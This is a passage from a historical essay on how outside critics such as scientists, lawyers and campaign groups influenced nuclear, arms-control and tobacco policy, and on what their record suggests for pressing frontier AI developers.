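# Outside scientists and watchdogs of hazardous industries, and what their record suggests for AI

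## What outside critics are and how they can have influence

In the spring of 1971 Daniel Ford, a young economist at Harvard, noticed that the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was giving the public thirty days to ask for a hearing on a new reactor at Plymouth, Massachusetts. The AEC then both promoted and licensed nuclear power. Ford took the matter to a few physicists in the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that grew out of a 1969 protest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they filed a petition hours before the deadline. By July the group's doubts about reactor cooling were on the national television news (Primack and von Hippel, 1974, *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*).

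Ford and the physicists were outside critics, meaning people or groups who challenge an industry's safety claims without working for the industry or its regulator. Scientists, doctors, lawyers and campaign groups have done this since 1945 in disputes over nuclear weapons, cigarettes, pesticides, missile defence, supersonic airliners, reactors and medicines. They do not have to be specialists in the field (Ford never studied physics at college). They have no power to close a plant or withdraw a drug, so they have influence only by getting a company, an agency, a court or a legislature to act.

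### Whistleblowers, advisers and regulators

A whistleblower works for the company or agency in question, or did until recently, and reveals what it would rather keep private. In 1972, someone inside the AEC mailed internal papers in unmarked envelopes to the reactor critics' lawyer. The sender was a whistleblower, while the lawyer was an outside critic. The public tends to believe insiders because they have first-hand knowledge. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory that the AEC funded, claimed that if everyone in the country received the radiation dose the AEC permitted, 17,000 more people would develop cancer each year. They later raised the figure to 32,000. In its published history of nuclear regulation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator, acknowledges that their position as insiders gave the claim special credibility,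 though most radiation specialists thought the risk far smaller. Gofman and Tamplin are borderline cases because they argued openly, in articles, books and testimony.

An official adviser sits on a government committee or panel set up to hear expert opinion. Von Hippel and Primack (1972), in *Public Interest Science*, call scientists in this role "insiders" and those who take an issue to the public and Congress "outsiders". The adviser may see secret material, and officials listen to the adviser, but they decide whether anyone else hears the advice. In November 1968 a White House panel under the chemist Kenneth Pitzer concluded that large underground bomb tests in the Aleutian Islands might set off earthquakes and tidal waves. The government kept the report secret, but the President's science adviser allowed Pitzer to give his personal views, and Pitzer helped to make the concerns public.

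Von Hippel and Primack write that few advisers did as much. Advisers feared losing their influence, and some believed that only an elected president should answer for policy. The two physicists also suspected that advisers shaped their advice to suit the client. In 1969 the US health secretary, Robert Finch, had to ban foods containing cyclamates, a sweetener that had caused cancer in animals, but he let manufacturers go on selling the same products as remedies for diabetes and obesity. An advisory committee he convened afterwards agreed with him. Then a group working with the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader published a critical study, Congress investigated, and the same committee, with almost no new evidence, reported that there was no acceptable evidence that the products worked. The outsiders changed the committee's conclusion, either because it bent to political pressure, as von Hippel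 and Primack believe, or because it looked harder once outsiders were watching.

Unlike an outside critic, a regulator can make binding decisions, but only within its statute. When critics in the 1960s complained that hot water from power stations was harming rivers, the AEC replied that the law let it regulate only radiation, and the Justice Department and the federal courts agreed. Outside critics have no such limit on the questions they can raise.

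The same person can hold more than one of these positions, at once or in turn. Henry Kendall, the physicist who became the Union's chief technical expert, had also advised the Defense Department for years as a member of Jason, a group of academic consultants. In an interview with Aaserud (1986), *Henry Kendall*, he said that few people do well as both insider and outsider but that most problems need some of each. He thought this was particularly true in fields such as nuclear arms, where outsiders cannot see secret information and friendly insiders have to keep the technical facts accurate. He also recalled a graduate student in nuclear engineering who left the Union on learning that he would have no future in his field as a critic. People who formally work for neither side can still depend on an industry if it controls the jobs in their profession.

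### Forms of leverage

Leverage is whatever lets a critic change what a company or agency does. Critics who succeed usually combine several forms of it.

The most obvious way for outside critics to have influence is to produce new evidence. For several years biologists protested against the American use of herbicides to strip forests and crops in South Vietnam, with little result. Then the American Association for the Advancement of Science paid for a commission of scientists to go there, and they came back with photographs and a detailed report of the damage. Von Hippel and Primack credit the commission with ending the programme, but their account suggests that public opinion also played a part, since the Association would fund the trip only after the public had turned against the whole war.

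Internal documents can do more than new research, because the company or agency cannot easily disown them. In 1966 a laboratory under government contract found that the weedkiller 2,4,5-T caused birth defects. Officials sent the report back for further study, and it became public only three and a half years later, as an indirect result of another Nader investigation. A manufacturer then suggested that an impurity was to blame. Scientists repeated the experiments, which had previously taken years, in about six weeks and found that both the weedkiller and the impurity caused birth defects. The government stopped using 2,4,5-T in Vietnam and restricted it at home.

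Publicity works by making a practice embarrassing. Scientists had complained among themselves for years that the US health department kept a blacklist, and twenty professional societies had privately petitioned it to stop. In June 1969 Bryce Nelson, a reporter for the journal *Science*, began a series of articles on the practice and obtained a list of forty-eight names, including a Nobel laureate. More than a hundred articles and editorials followed within six months, and the department ended the practice in January 1970. *When Outsiders Can Be Effective*, another chapter by Primack and von Hippel from 1974, describes this case and a less clear-cut one from Colorado, where a local committee of scientists disclosed that the Army was storing nerve-gas bombs under the approach to Denver's airport. The Army proposed to send the gas across the country by rail and dump it in the Atlantic. After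 another outcry, it promised to destroy the gas on site instead. Its efforts slackened when public attention faded, and it promised to start at once only after renewed pressure from Denver in 1973.

Critics with a legal right to be heard do not have to win over the public first. Once Ford had filed his petition by the deadline, the AEC had to deal with him whether or not the press was interested. Allies inside the industry or agency help critics ask the right questions, as Ford and Kendall found when they visited the AEC's own reactor researchers.

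Companies may mind the power to delay more than any other form of influence, because delay costs them money whether or not the critics are right. The dispute over hot water from power stations is an example. Cooling towers and ponds would have solved the problem, but utilities at first refused to pay for them. Congress eventually gave the AEC authority over the matter, but the NRC's history attributes the utilities' change of course more to their own calculation that lawsuits, late openings and lost public esteem were costing them more than the towers would. By 1971 most nuclear plants under construction or planned on inland waterways had cooling systems. The most prominent attack on the AEC for failing to regulate the hot water was a 1969 article in *Sports Illustrated*. The same history describes the article as distorted and exaggerated, though it added to a growing view that nuclear power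 was part of the environmental problem.

Critics need more leverage when the other side has more to lose. Moving some obsolete gas bombs was cheap, and embarrassment alone was nearly enough. When billions of dollars depended on a policy, Primack and von Hippel found that the fights were long and bitter, and that scientists won only with the support of large numbers of other citizens. It helped if people could see a danger to themselves. Most technical questions never attract that kind of support because the public has no feeling for the ideas involved, so a court or a hearing is a more promising place to raise them.

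Critics also have to be believed. Reporters in the early 1970s relied heavily on official sources, and a story that only reported a scientist's claim tended to run on an inside page, if at all. Some critics got around this by quoting the government's own studies against it. In later disputes over plutonium and underground nuclear blasts to release natural gas, the Colorado committee published technical questions and challenged the agency to answer them, so that anyone could check the claim of safety. Primack and von Hippel thought that surprisingly few scientific critics exaggerated, since a scientist who misstates facts damages their reputation. The regulator's historians are more critical. They acknowledge that some opponents of nuclear power were well informed and responsible, but call others one-sided and inaccurate, and complain that corrections never got as much attention as the original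 stories.

### Legal terms

Several of these forms of leverage depend on procedures that have names of their own, most of them American.

- Licensing hearing: a formal proceeding on whether one plant or product may operate. The hearing that Ford's group requested concerned the Plymouth reactor and no other.
- Rulemaking: the procedure by which a government agency writes a binding general rule, usually after inviting public evidence. When critics raised emergency cooling in the hearings on several separate reactors, the AEC moved the question into one rulemaking hearing for all of them, which took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript.
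- Intervenor: an outside party with the right to give evidence and question witnesses in such a proceeding. Ford and Kendall (1974), in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, count sixty citizens' groups in the coalition that intervened in that rulemaking.
- Discovery: the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can force the other to hand over internal documents. According to the NRC's description of its own hearings, discovery also takes place in the formal, trial-like kind, though most cases follow a looser procedure.
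- Standing to sue: the requirement that people who go to court show that the decision they object to affects them. A family living beside a proposed reactor would normally find this easier than a campaigner in another state.
- Environmental impact statement: the written analysis of environmental effects that US federal agencies have owed before major actions since 1970. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs reactor in Maryland, that the AEC had read this duty far too narrowly.

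Each of these rights comes with conditions, which agencies can change. In 1971 the AEC required an intervenor to take part fully in a proceeding that might last many months. Today, according to the NRC's *Public Involvement in Hearings*, a would-be intervenor ordinarily has sixty days to file, must show a personal stake much as a plaintiff would in court, and must raise at least one specific dispute of law or fact, supported by expert opinion or documents. Anyone who doesn't meet these requirements can at most make a short statement, if the presiding officer allows it. A proposal in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal of rules and notices, would set strict deadlines for contested nuclear hearings, require more evidence at the outset and cut back discovery.

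### The question for AI, and the choice of cases

People who worry about where artificial intelligence is heading disagree about how to influence the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models of their time. Some build leading models themselves, in the hope that a leading developer can influence the field from within. Others stay outside and press the developers through research, publicity, law or politics. A person may support both approaches or move from one to the other. The record of outside critics in older industries bears mainly on the second approach, because it shows how much people managed to do without building the thing they were worried about.

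That record covers nuclear weapons, smoking, DDT, missile defence and the supersonic airliner, reactor safety, and drug data. In each case, people outside the industry and its regulator made a definite claim about safety or harm, the dispute lasted long enough to have a visible outcome, and participants or historians wrote it down. Those conditions favour famous cases, in which the critics mostly had some success, because historians rarely write about critics who were ignored.

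The early literature has the same slant. In *Advice and Dissent*, which contains both of their chapters, Primack and von Hippel (1974) picked controversies that had "erupted into national debates". They reported that in every one, scientists' public activities had counted for more than confidential advice. But an issue that scientists had failed to make public could hardly have been on the list. Two years earlier, Primack and von Hippel had conceded that they could "equally easily" compile a list of protests by scientists that had had little effect on federal policy. They were also writing to recruit more scientists to the work.

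So the six histories can show how critics gained influence and which obstacles they met, but not how likely critics are to gain it. An account deserves more trust when the critics' friends and the regulator's own historians agree on it, as they largely do on reactor cooling. Both groups say the AEC rushed out a rule to keep its licensing on schedule and lost credibility as a result.

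## Atomic scientists and nuclear weapons: the Federation of American Scientists and Pugwash

The first large group of scientists to campaign on the dangers of a technology after 1945 had built it themselves. On 3 October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, Congress received the May-Johnson bill, which the US Army had helped to draft. It would have put all atomic energy under a commission of military and civilian experts. It would also have set prison terms of up to five or ten years (later accounts differ) for breaking its secrecy rules. Many physicists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that had made the bomb, thought the bill endangered their whole discipline.

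### The campaign for civilian control

Representative Andrew May, one of the sponsors, at first allowed only one day of hearings. Most of the witnesses were close to the War Department, among them General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. Leo Szilard, Harold Urey and Edward Condon, who had all worked on the project, protested, and members of Congress and the public supported them. May added a second day, and Szilard testified.

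The Army had unintentionally helped the scientists to organise by gathering them in a few large laboratories, where they got to know one another (Garisto 2021, *December 1945*). When the bill appeared, scientists in Chicago sent telegrams to Los Alamos, and those at Oak Ridge telephoned New York. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, supported the bill, and his former colleagues there were still arguing about it in mid-October. By the end of the month, scientists at the four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week.

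In November they formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists, with a small office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and one of the two big union federations backed the campaign for civilian control. By the end of the month, President Truman had withdrawn his support for the bill. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* also attributes his decision to an analysis by one of his officials, John Snyder, who objected that the bill did too little for peaceful research.

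Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a replacement bill in December, and Condon advised the Senate committee that worked on it. Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946. It gave control to the five civilian commissioners of a new agency, the AEC, and added a military committee to reassure the armed forces.

The scientists did much worse on secrecy. After a spy case alarmed Congress in February 1946, last-minute changes to the bill added heavy punishments for passing on nuclear secrets, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Categories of nuclear information became "born secret", or classified from the start unless officials chose to release them. The AEC itself turned out to be a mixed blessing, and twenty-five years later Daniel Ford and the Union of Concerned Scientists were fighting it over reactor safety.

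### What the bomb's builders had

In his 1968 history of the campaign, Donald Strickland called it "the first large confrontation of scientists and politicians in American history". The case is unusual because no later critics had the same standing. These scientists had made the weapon in secret and it had worked, so nobody could tell them they did not understand it. The press treated them as almost superhuman. Ford, by contrast, had to persuade people that an economist could say anything useful about reactor cooling.

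The government also could not run its laboratories without physicists, many of whom were free to return to universities. The Nuclear Museum's history quotes Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, as saying that physicists were unable, rather than unwilling, to work for the government. Someone who studies lung cancer has no comparable leverage over a tobacco company.

The atomic scientists were also largely insiders. In the autumn of 1945 many of them still worked at sites that the Army ran, which makes them more like John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, the AEC-funded scientists who attacked the agency's radiation limits, than like Ford. Their timing was good too, because Congress had to decide who would run the wartime plants and no company had yet invested money that depended on the decision.

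### International control

The scientists wanted international control as well as civilian control. Their slogan was "No secret; no defense; world control!" They argued that other countries would build bombs because the basic physics was available to everyone, and that no defence could stop enough of those bombs. Only an international authority could therefore prevent an arms race.

The atomic scientists were right that the bomb could not be kept secret for long. In *One World or None*, a 1946 collection of essays that sold about 100,000 copies, Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that another industrial country could build a bomb in about six years. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with help from its spies. The scientists knew less about how to get from this forecast to a treaty. The journalist Elmer Davis, who reviewed the book, found it convincing on physics but alarmingly innocent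 about politics.

An episode described in the online magazine Inkstick gives some support to Davis's complaint. Four scientists at Oak Ridge, who believed that every country would have to give up its armies and its power to declare war, wrote to 154 prominent people, mostly American and British, to ask how to set up a world government. More than a hundred replied, and the scientists compiled the answers into a report in 1947. They disagreed about whether to press for a world government at once or to start from the United Nations and work up. Meanwhile, the United States had put a plan for international control to the United Nations in 1946, and the Soviet Union had rejected it.

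The difference from the domestic campaign seems to be that Congress could grant civilian control by itself, and the scientists could lobby Congress. International control needed Stalin's agreement, and they had no way to pressure him. It was also unclear whether their own government would have accepted the loss of sovereignty that the Oak Ridge group had in mind.

### Investigations by Congress and the FBI

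The campaign of 1946 had made an enemy of J. Parnell Thomas, a Republican congressman who wanted the military to keep control of atomic energy. In June 1946, as the House began to debate McMahon's bill, the House Committee on Un-American Activities (HUAC), which hunted for Communists, started investigating the scientists at Oak Ridge. Thomas wrote in a magazine that scientists had a weakness for signing petitions and joining Communist fronts. He became the committee's chairman after the Republicans won the House that autumn.

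His main target was Condon, who by then directed the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. On 1 March 1948 the committee called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". It objected to his associations, especially his membership of a society that exchanged published research with Soviet scientists. It did not accuse him of doing anything illegal or improper, as Wang (2001) shows in *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*. The committee also quoted an FBI letter which reported that he had been in contact with an alleged spy, but left out the next sentence, which said there was no evidence that the contacts were related to spying.

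The federation denounced the report as a smear, and the main scientific societies defended Condon. The AEC cleared him, and Truman appeared on a platform with him and attacked the smears. Thomas soon went to prison for padding his payroll. Other members of the committee revived the charges in 1951, and Condon left the government for a job at Corning Glass Works. In June 1954 he received a security clearance for a Navy project there, but in October the Navy secretary revoked it after a newspaper reported the story. Richard Nixon, then vice president, claimed credit while campaigning in Montana. After four reviews, Condon gave up rather than face a fifth. New York University then withdrew an offer to make him head of its physics department, amid rumours that it would lose federal money if he came. He found a permanent university post in 1956.

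Condon was famous and had the president on his side. Most scientists who lost a clearance had neither advantage, and some never learned why they had lost it. By 1950, according to the Nuclear Museum, about a tenth of American scientists and engineers had to make loyalty pledges to keep their clearances.

Informers attended the federation's meetings. *The Early FAS and the FBI*, the federation's account based on FBI files, describes a Navy scientist whose superiors sent him, reluctantly, to join a local chapter and report on it. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, was apparently annoyed because he thought spying on the federation was his job. Later Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, noticed that the federation's newsletter disagreed with the government about atomic energy, and asked whether the attorney general had considered the federation for his list of subversive organisations. The FBI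 replied that it had investigated and had not found the federation to be Communist-dominated.

The government never banned the federation or put it on the list, but fear of an accusation had already changed how its leaders behaved. In July 1946 they dismissed the director of its educational arm, apparently over doubts about his loyalty, and thirteen of its fourteen staff resigned. *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a Physics World review of Wang's book on the period, summarises her argument that the scientists, who had won in 1946 by campaigning in public, turned under pressure to private negotiation over limited goals. In her account, this seemed to work for a while, but they lost nearly all their influence over science and security policy as a result.

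The investigations were probably not the only cause. The federation was $10,000 in debt by September 1946, a large sum for a group that had spent about $23,000 that year. After international control failed, its allies could no longer agree on what to campaign for. A committee under Albert Einstein that had raised most of the movement's money stopped fundraising in 1948 because its members had no common position to offer donors. Still, the secret work that gave the scientists their influence also left them vulnerable, because the government could take it away.

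### Pugwash

The next attempt followed an accident in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was much larger than expected. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died. Governments said that fallout posed little danger, but some scientists publicly disagreed. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, signed by Einstein and nine others, that asked scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet.

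In July 1957 twenty-two scientists from ten countries did so, on the estate of a steel magnate in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. They came from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China, among other countries. The meetings that followed, almost every year, took the village's name. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, describe how they worked. A small committee chose whom to invite. Scientists came as individuals and not as delegates of their governments, and for three to five days they read papers and argued in private. Afterwards the organisers published a statement of findings and sent it to heads of state. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had signed the manifesto, ran the organisation until 1973 on very little money. (Patrons and later the host countries' science academies paid for the conferences.)

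Pugwash worked in almost the opposite way to the federation's 1945 campaign. It published statements, but its main use was to let people with access to their own governments hear what the other side's experts thought. A scientist could suggest an idea without committing anybody, and officials could take it up or ignore it. In 1967 Rotblat described Pugwash as "an unofficial channel of communication through which ideas could be ventilated" before governments considered them. Diplomats call this second-track diplomacy, and some recent private dialogues on AI have copied it.

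Western officials at first regarded Pugwash as politically unreliable, but over the 1960s and 1970s many came to see it as useful. Heads of state sent messages to the conferences, Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev later praised its work, and Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. None of this proves that Pugwash changed a policy, since a politician can easily send a friendly message.

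The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who studied the Soviet side, makes the most specific claims. He gives Pugwash a role in preparing two treaties: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited the superpowers' missile defences, and the 1987 treaty that abolished their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Kraft and colleagues are more cautious. They think Pugwash arguably improved the climate for government policymaking and may also have influenced policy directly. Much of the evidence is still classified, and informal conversations leave few records. American scientists were also campaigning publicly at home on missile defence in the years before the 1972 treaty, so it is hard to say how much the private talks added.

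Historians also doubt how far the participants could act on their own. The Communist countries sent official delegations, and some Western participants may have had government ties too, since American scientists gathered intelligence at other international exchanges in the 1950s. In 1971 Lawrence Scheinman, a political scientist, questioned whether Pugwash was consistently non-governmental. Harsher critics have described Western scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Evangelista himself says that the political thaw after Stalin's death made the dialogue possible, so the scientists could start talking only once their governments would let them.

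But a delegate who speaks for his government can be useful in a private meeting, as long as everyone knows he does. American scientists went to Pugwash to learn what Soviet officials might accept, and a Soviet physicist with no connection to the state could not have told them. The bigger danger was that Western scientists would mistake an official line for a colleague's honest opinion.

### Seismic stations beside the Soviet test site, 1986

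An idea's path towards a treaty is easier to trace in a later case, a project to show that outsiders could detect underground nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1963 banning tests in the air, under water and in space, but they went on testing underground. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but the United States did not ratify the agreement. By the mid-1980s the Reagan administration was arguing that the Soviet Union had broken the limit several times, and that nobody could reliably check a complete ban.

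Both claims depended on seismology. An explosion sends waves through the ground, and seismologists estimate its size from the strength of those waves. The officials who suspected cheating compared Soviet tests in Kazakhstan with American tests in Nevada. But the rock under Nevada absorbs more of the energy, so a Soviet explosion of the same size looks bigger from a distance. Lynn Sykes, Jack Evernden and other American seismologists corrected for this and argued that no Soviet test in Kazakhstan had gone over the limit. Scientists at government laboratories mostly disagreed.

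Opponents of a ban also worried that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. When the United States tried this in a Mississippi salt mine in 1966, the cavity weakened slow seismic waves, at one or two cycles per second, about sixtyfold, though theory had predicted about two hundredfold, and it weakened faster waves less. Instruments that recorded fast waves fairly close to a test site ought therefore to make cheating much harder, but no Western scientist had been able to put any near the Soviet site.

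On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. On 9 July a team from three American universities set up the first one in Kazakhstan. The team started with portable seismometers on the surface, then had boreholes drilled for more sensitive ones 70 to 100 metres into granite, where there is less background noise (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*). The project's backers expected the borehole seismometers to detect explosions at the test site as small as a few tons.

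On 21 July the surface instruments recorded a seismic event 626 kilometres away, with a clear signal up to at least thirty cycles per second. This suggested that high-frequency waves travel well through the rock of Kazakhstan. But the event had a magnitude of 4.6, and a monitoring system would have to detect events of about magnitude 2.5. Over the next three years the two sides set off chemical explosions to calibrate the stations. Two Russian geophysicists, Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), conclude in *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* ("The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests") that the project proved underground explosions could be detected, located and measured. That may be a little strong, because the people measuring the calibration explosions knew their locations and sizes, and detecting a test that someone is trying to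 hide is harder.

The stations also showed that the Soviet government would let Americans work near its most secret sites, though they could not enter the test site itself. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported in July that Moscow had not decided whether the Americans could keep recording if it resumed the tests it had stopped the year before. Thomas Cochran, the NRDC scientist who had thought of the project, suspected that the Soviets did not want precise measurements of their explosions.

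The American government was no more welcoming. It would not let the Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada unless they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of a rival method of measuring explosions that the administration preferred. The seismologists refused, so their partners had to choose the American sites without them.

The project had a quick effect in Congress. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says that several moderate members had taken the agreement as a sign that Soviet attitudes to inspection were changing, though this is the group's account of its own success. Negotiators from the House and Senate dropped the measure a few days before Reagan met Gorbachev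 in Iceland.

The United States ratified the 1974 limit only in 1990. Amramina and Pilipenko credit the project with breaking the deadlock, because it demonstrated the method to both governments and undermined the accusations of Soviet cheating. Their evidence is weaker on this point than on the seismology. They both belong to the institute that ran the Soviet side, they rely partly on interviews with participants, and relations between the two countries were improving quickly for other reasons. It seems safer to say that the project removed a technical excuse for delay. It did not achieve Cochran's real goal of ending all testing, and governments did not agree on a treaty to do that until 1996.

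The Soviet scientists had also needed Gorbachev's support, without which the Academy could hardly have let foreigners install instruments around a nuclear test site. The defence ministry and the ministry that built the bombs both opposed monitoring agreements with the Americans. Gorbachev wanted to show that he was serious about arms control, and working with a private American group let him do so while Reagan's officials were refusing to negotiate a test ban.

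## Epidemiologists and smoking, 1950 to the present

Epidemiologists look for the causes of disease by comparing groups of people. Those who linked cigarettes to lung cancer around 1950 took their evidence from hospital wards and death registers, so they did not need the tobacco companies' permission to collect it. The seismologists of 1986, by contrast, could not put an instrument in Kazakhstan until the Soviet government agreed.

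In England and Wales, doctors recorded 612 deaths from lung cancer in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Some experts thought that better diagnosis explained most of the rise. Others blamed coal smoke, car exhaust or the dust from newly tarred roads. Two German studies, from 1939 and 1943, had pointed to cigarettes. According to a 2020 review, *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, English-speaking scientists rarely cited them until much later, partly because of the war.

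### Comparing patients in hospital

The first design was the case-control study, in which researchers find people who already have a disease and similar people who do not, then ask both groups about their past.

In the United States, a medical student named Ernst Wynder began collecting case histories after watching the autopsy of a man who had smoked two packs a day. He won over Evarts Graham, a well-known chest surgeon and heavy smoker who was sceptical at first (The ASCO Post, *Paving the Way for the Surgeon General's Report*). Their 1950 paper, *Tobacco smoking as a possible etiologic factor in bronchiogenic carcinoma*, reported on 684 cases. Among 605 men with the main types of lung cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers and 51.2% smoked more than twenty cigarettes a day. Among men of similar age in hospital for other reasons, they estimated that 14.6% were non-smokers and 19.1% smoked more than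 twenty a day.

Richard Doll, a doctor at Britain's publicly funded Medical Research Council, and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill were doing much the same in London. They had expected a different result, and Doll thought cars or tarred roads were the most likely cause of lung cancer. Both men smoked, but by 1949 the results had persuaded Doll to stop. The council's head advised them to check the finding outside London before publishing, and while they were doing so, the Americans published first.

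In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Doll and Hill compared 709 lung cancer patients from twenty London hospitals with 709 patients who did not have cancer. For each lung cancer patient, an interviewer chose a comparison patient of the same sex and age group, usually in the same hospital. Doll and Hill defined a smoker as anyone who had ever smoked a cigarette a day for a year. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group.

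Those four numbers give a rough measure of the danger. There were about 324 smokers for every non-smoker among the lung cancer patients and about 23 among the others, which gives an odds ratio of about 14. For an uncommon disease, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, meaning how many times as likely smokers are to get the disease as non-smokers. This estimate is shaky because only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers. But among the men who smoked, those with lung cancer had also smoked more heavily, with 26% smoking 25 or more cigarettes a day, against 13.5% of the others.

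Interviewers nearly always knew which patients had lung cancer, and they might have biased the results by questioning those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could check for this because the interviewers had mistakenly believed that 209 other patients had lung cancer. Those patients had smoked about as much as the rest of the patients without the disease, and much less than the patients who had it.

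Doll and Hill still had to determine whether the association was causal. Patients had started smoking long before they fell ill, so the disease could not have caused the habit. Doll and Hill also could not think of anything that would make people both take up smoking and develop lung cancer decades later. They concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in the disease. However, patients with lung cancer were slightly less likely than others to say that they inhaled, which did not fit this conclusion. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who advised the British tobacco manufacturers, later emphasized this result and suggested that the same genes might incline people to both smoking and cancer.

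### Following the doctors

The paper attracted less attention than its authors had expected. An editorial in the same issue of the British Medical Journal, *Cigarettes and Cancer* (1950), called smoking the most likely of the suspected causes. But Doll recalled in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (2000) that most of the senior doctors and cancer researchers who advised the Ministry of Health did not believe smoking was a cause, and that they advised against publicity for fear of scaring people. The pathologist Ernest Kennaway had pointed to cigarettes on statistical grounds in 1947. According to *Medicine and the Public*, a history of the period, his work carried little weight because few people then accepted statistics as a way of explaining disease.

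Doll and Hill then tried a second design, the cohort study, which starts with healthy people, records their habits and tracks what they die of. This avoids the problem of sick people misremembering their past, and it produces actual death rates, which a case-control study cannot. Hill suggested using doctors because the law required them to keep their names on a register, which would make them easy to trace. In October 1951, with the help of the British Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, they sent about 60,000 questionnaires. About 40,000 doctors replied, including some 34,440 men with usable answers. The official who kept the country's death records then told the researchers whenever a doctor died.

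Within two and a half years, enough doctors had died for Doll and Hill to publish a first report, *The mortality of doctors in relation to their smoking habits* (1954). Lung cancer deaths were concentrated among cigarette smokers, especially heavy ones, as Doll and Hill had predicted. The study continued for decades. In *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (2005), Doll, Peto and colleagues counted 1,052 lung cancer deaths among the men in fifty years. They adjusted the rates for age and calendar year.

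| Men's smoking habits | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men per year | Relative to men who never smoked |
|---|---|---|
| Never smoked | 16.9 | 1 |
| Former cigarette smokers | 68.8 | 4.1 |
| 1–14 cigarettes a day | 130.6 | 7.7 |
| 15–24 a day | 233.8 | 13.8 |
| 25 or more a day | 415.2 | 24.6 |

The last column gives the relative risk, which for the heaviest smokers is 415.2 divided by 16.9, or about 25. Each year, about 40 in every 10,000 of these men died of lung cancer, compared with fewer than 2 in every 10,000 men who had never smoked. In 1950, Doll and Hill had guessed that the heaviest smokers ran about fifty times the risk, on assumptions they called speculative. The later figure is about half that, but still very large for a common habit.

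The American Cancer Society, a charity, ran an even larger study, in which 22,000 volunteers collected the smoking histories of 187,766 men. In June 1954 the researchers in charge, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn, reported that regular cigarette smokers were dying at a rate 63% higher than men who had never smoked (the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Covering Cancer?* describes the press coverage). Hammond told Doll that the society had set up the study to disprove the link between smoking and lung cancer.

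None of these researchers needed the industry's cooperation, because patients and doctors knew how much they smoked, hospitals made the diagnoses, and the state registered deaths. The critics of reactor cooling, by contrast, had to work from experiments the AEC had paid for. But the epidemiologists did depend on official help, since one public body funded Doll and Hill and another reported the deaths.

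### The industry's reply

The American companies became alarmed in late 1953, after Wynder, Graham and a colleague produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. On 4 January 1954 the companies published an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. They questioned the research, said they believed cigarettes were not harmful, and promised to put people's health above every other business consideration. They also announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee to investigate. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, from a research group at the University of Bath, describes how the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building.

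The committee gave grants to real scientists, though much of the work concerned cancer in general and could not have settled whether cigarettes caused it. The grants mainly let the companies say that research was still under way. The committee's scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, a respected geneticist, was available to comment whenever a new study came out, as he did on Hammond and Horn's. An executive at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, described the strategy in a 1969 memo with the words "Doubt is our product".

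The companies could keep selling cigarettes without winning the scientific argument because smokers wanted reassurance. The companies also promoted filter cigarettes as milder. Cigarette consumption per American adult fell by almost a tenth between 1952 and 1954, then recovered and reached a record in 1963.

In November 1953 a British government panel concluded in private that the association between smoking and lung cancer was real and that smoking was probably a cause. The health minister reported this to Parliament the following February but stressed how much remained uncertain. The government, which then got a large part of its revenue from tobacco duty, left smokers to make up their own minds.

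### From official reports to warning labels

In March 1962 the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body independent of the government, published *Smoking and Health*. The college told the public that cigarettes caused lung cancer and asked ministers to restrict advertising, raise tobacco taxes and limit smoking in public places. It had influence because people who could not judge a statistical argument could still trust their doctors. In 1965 the British government banned cigarette advertising on television, but for decades it handled most other marketing through voluntary agreements with the companies.

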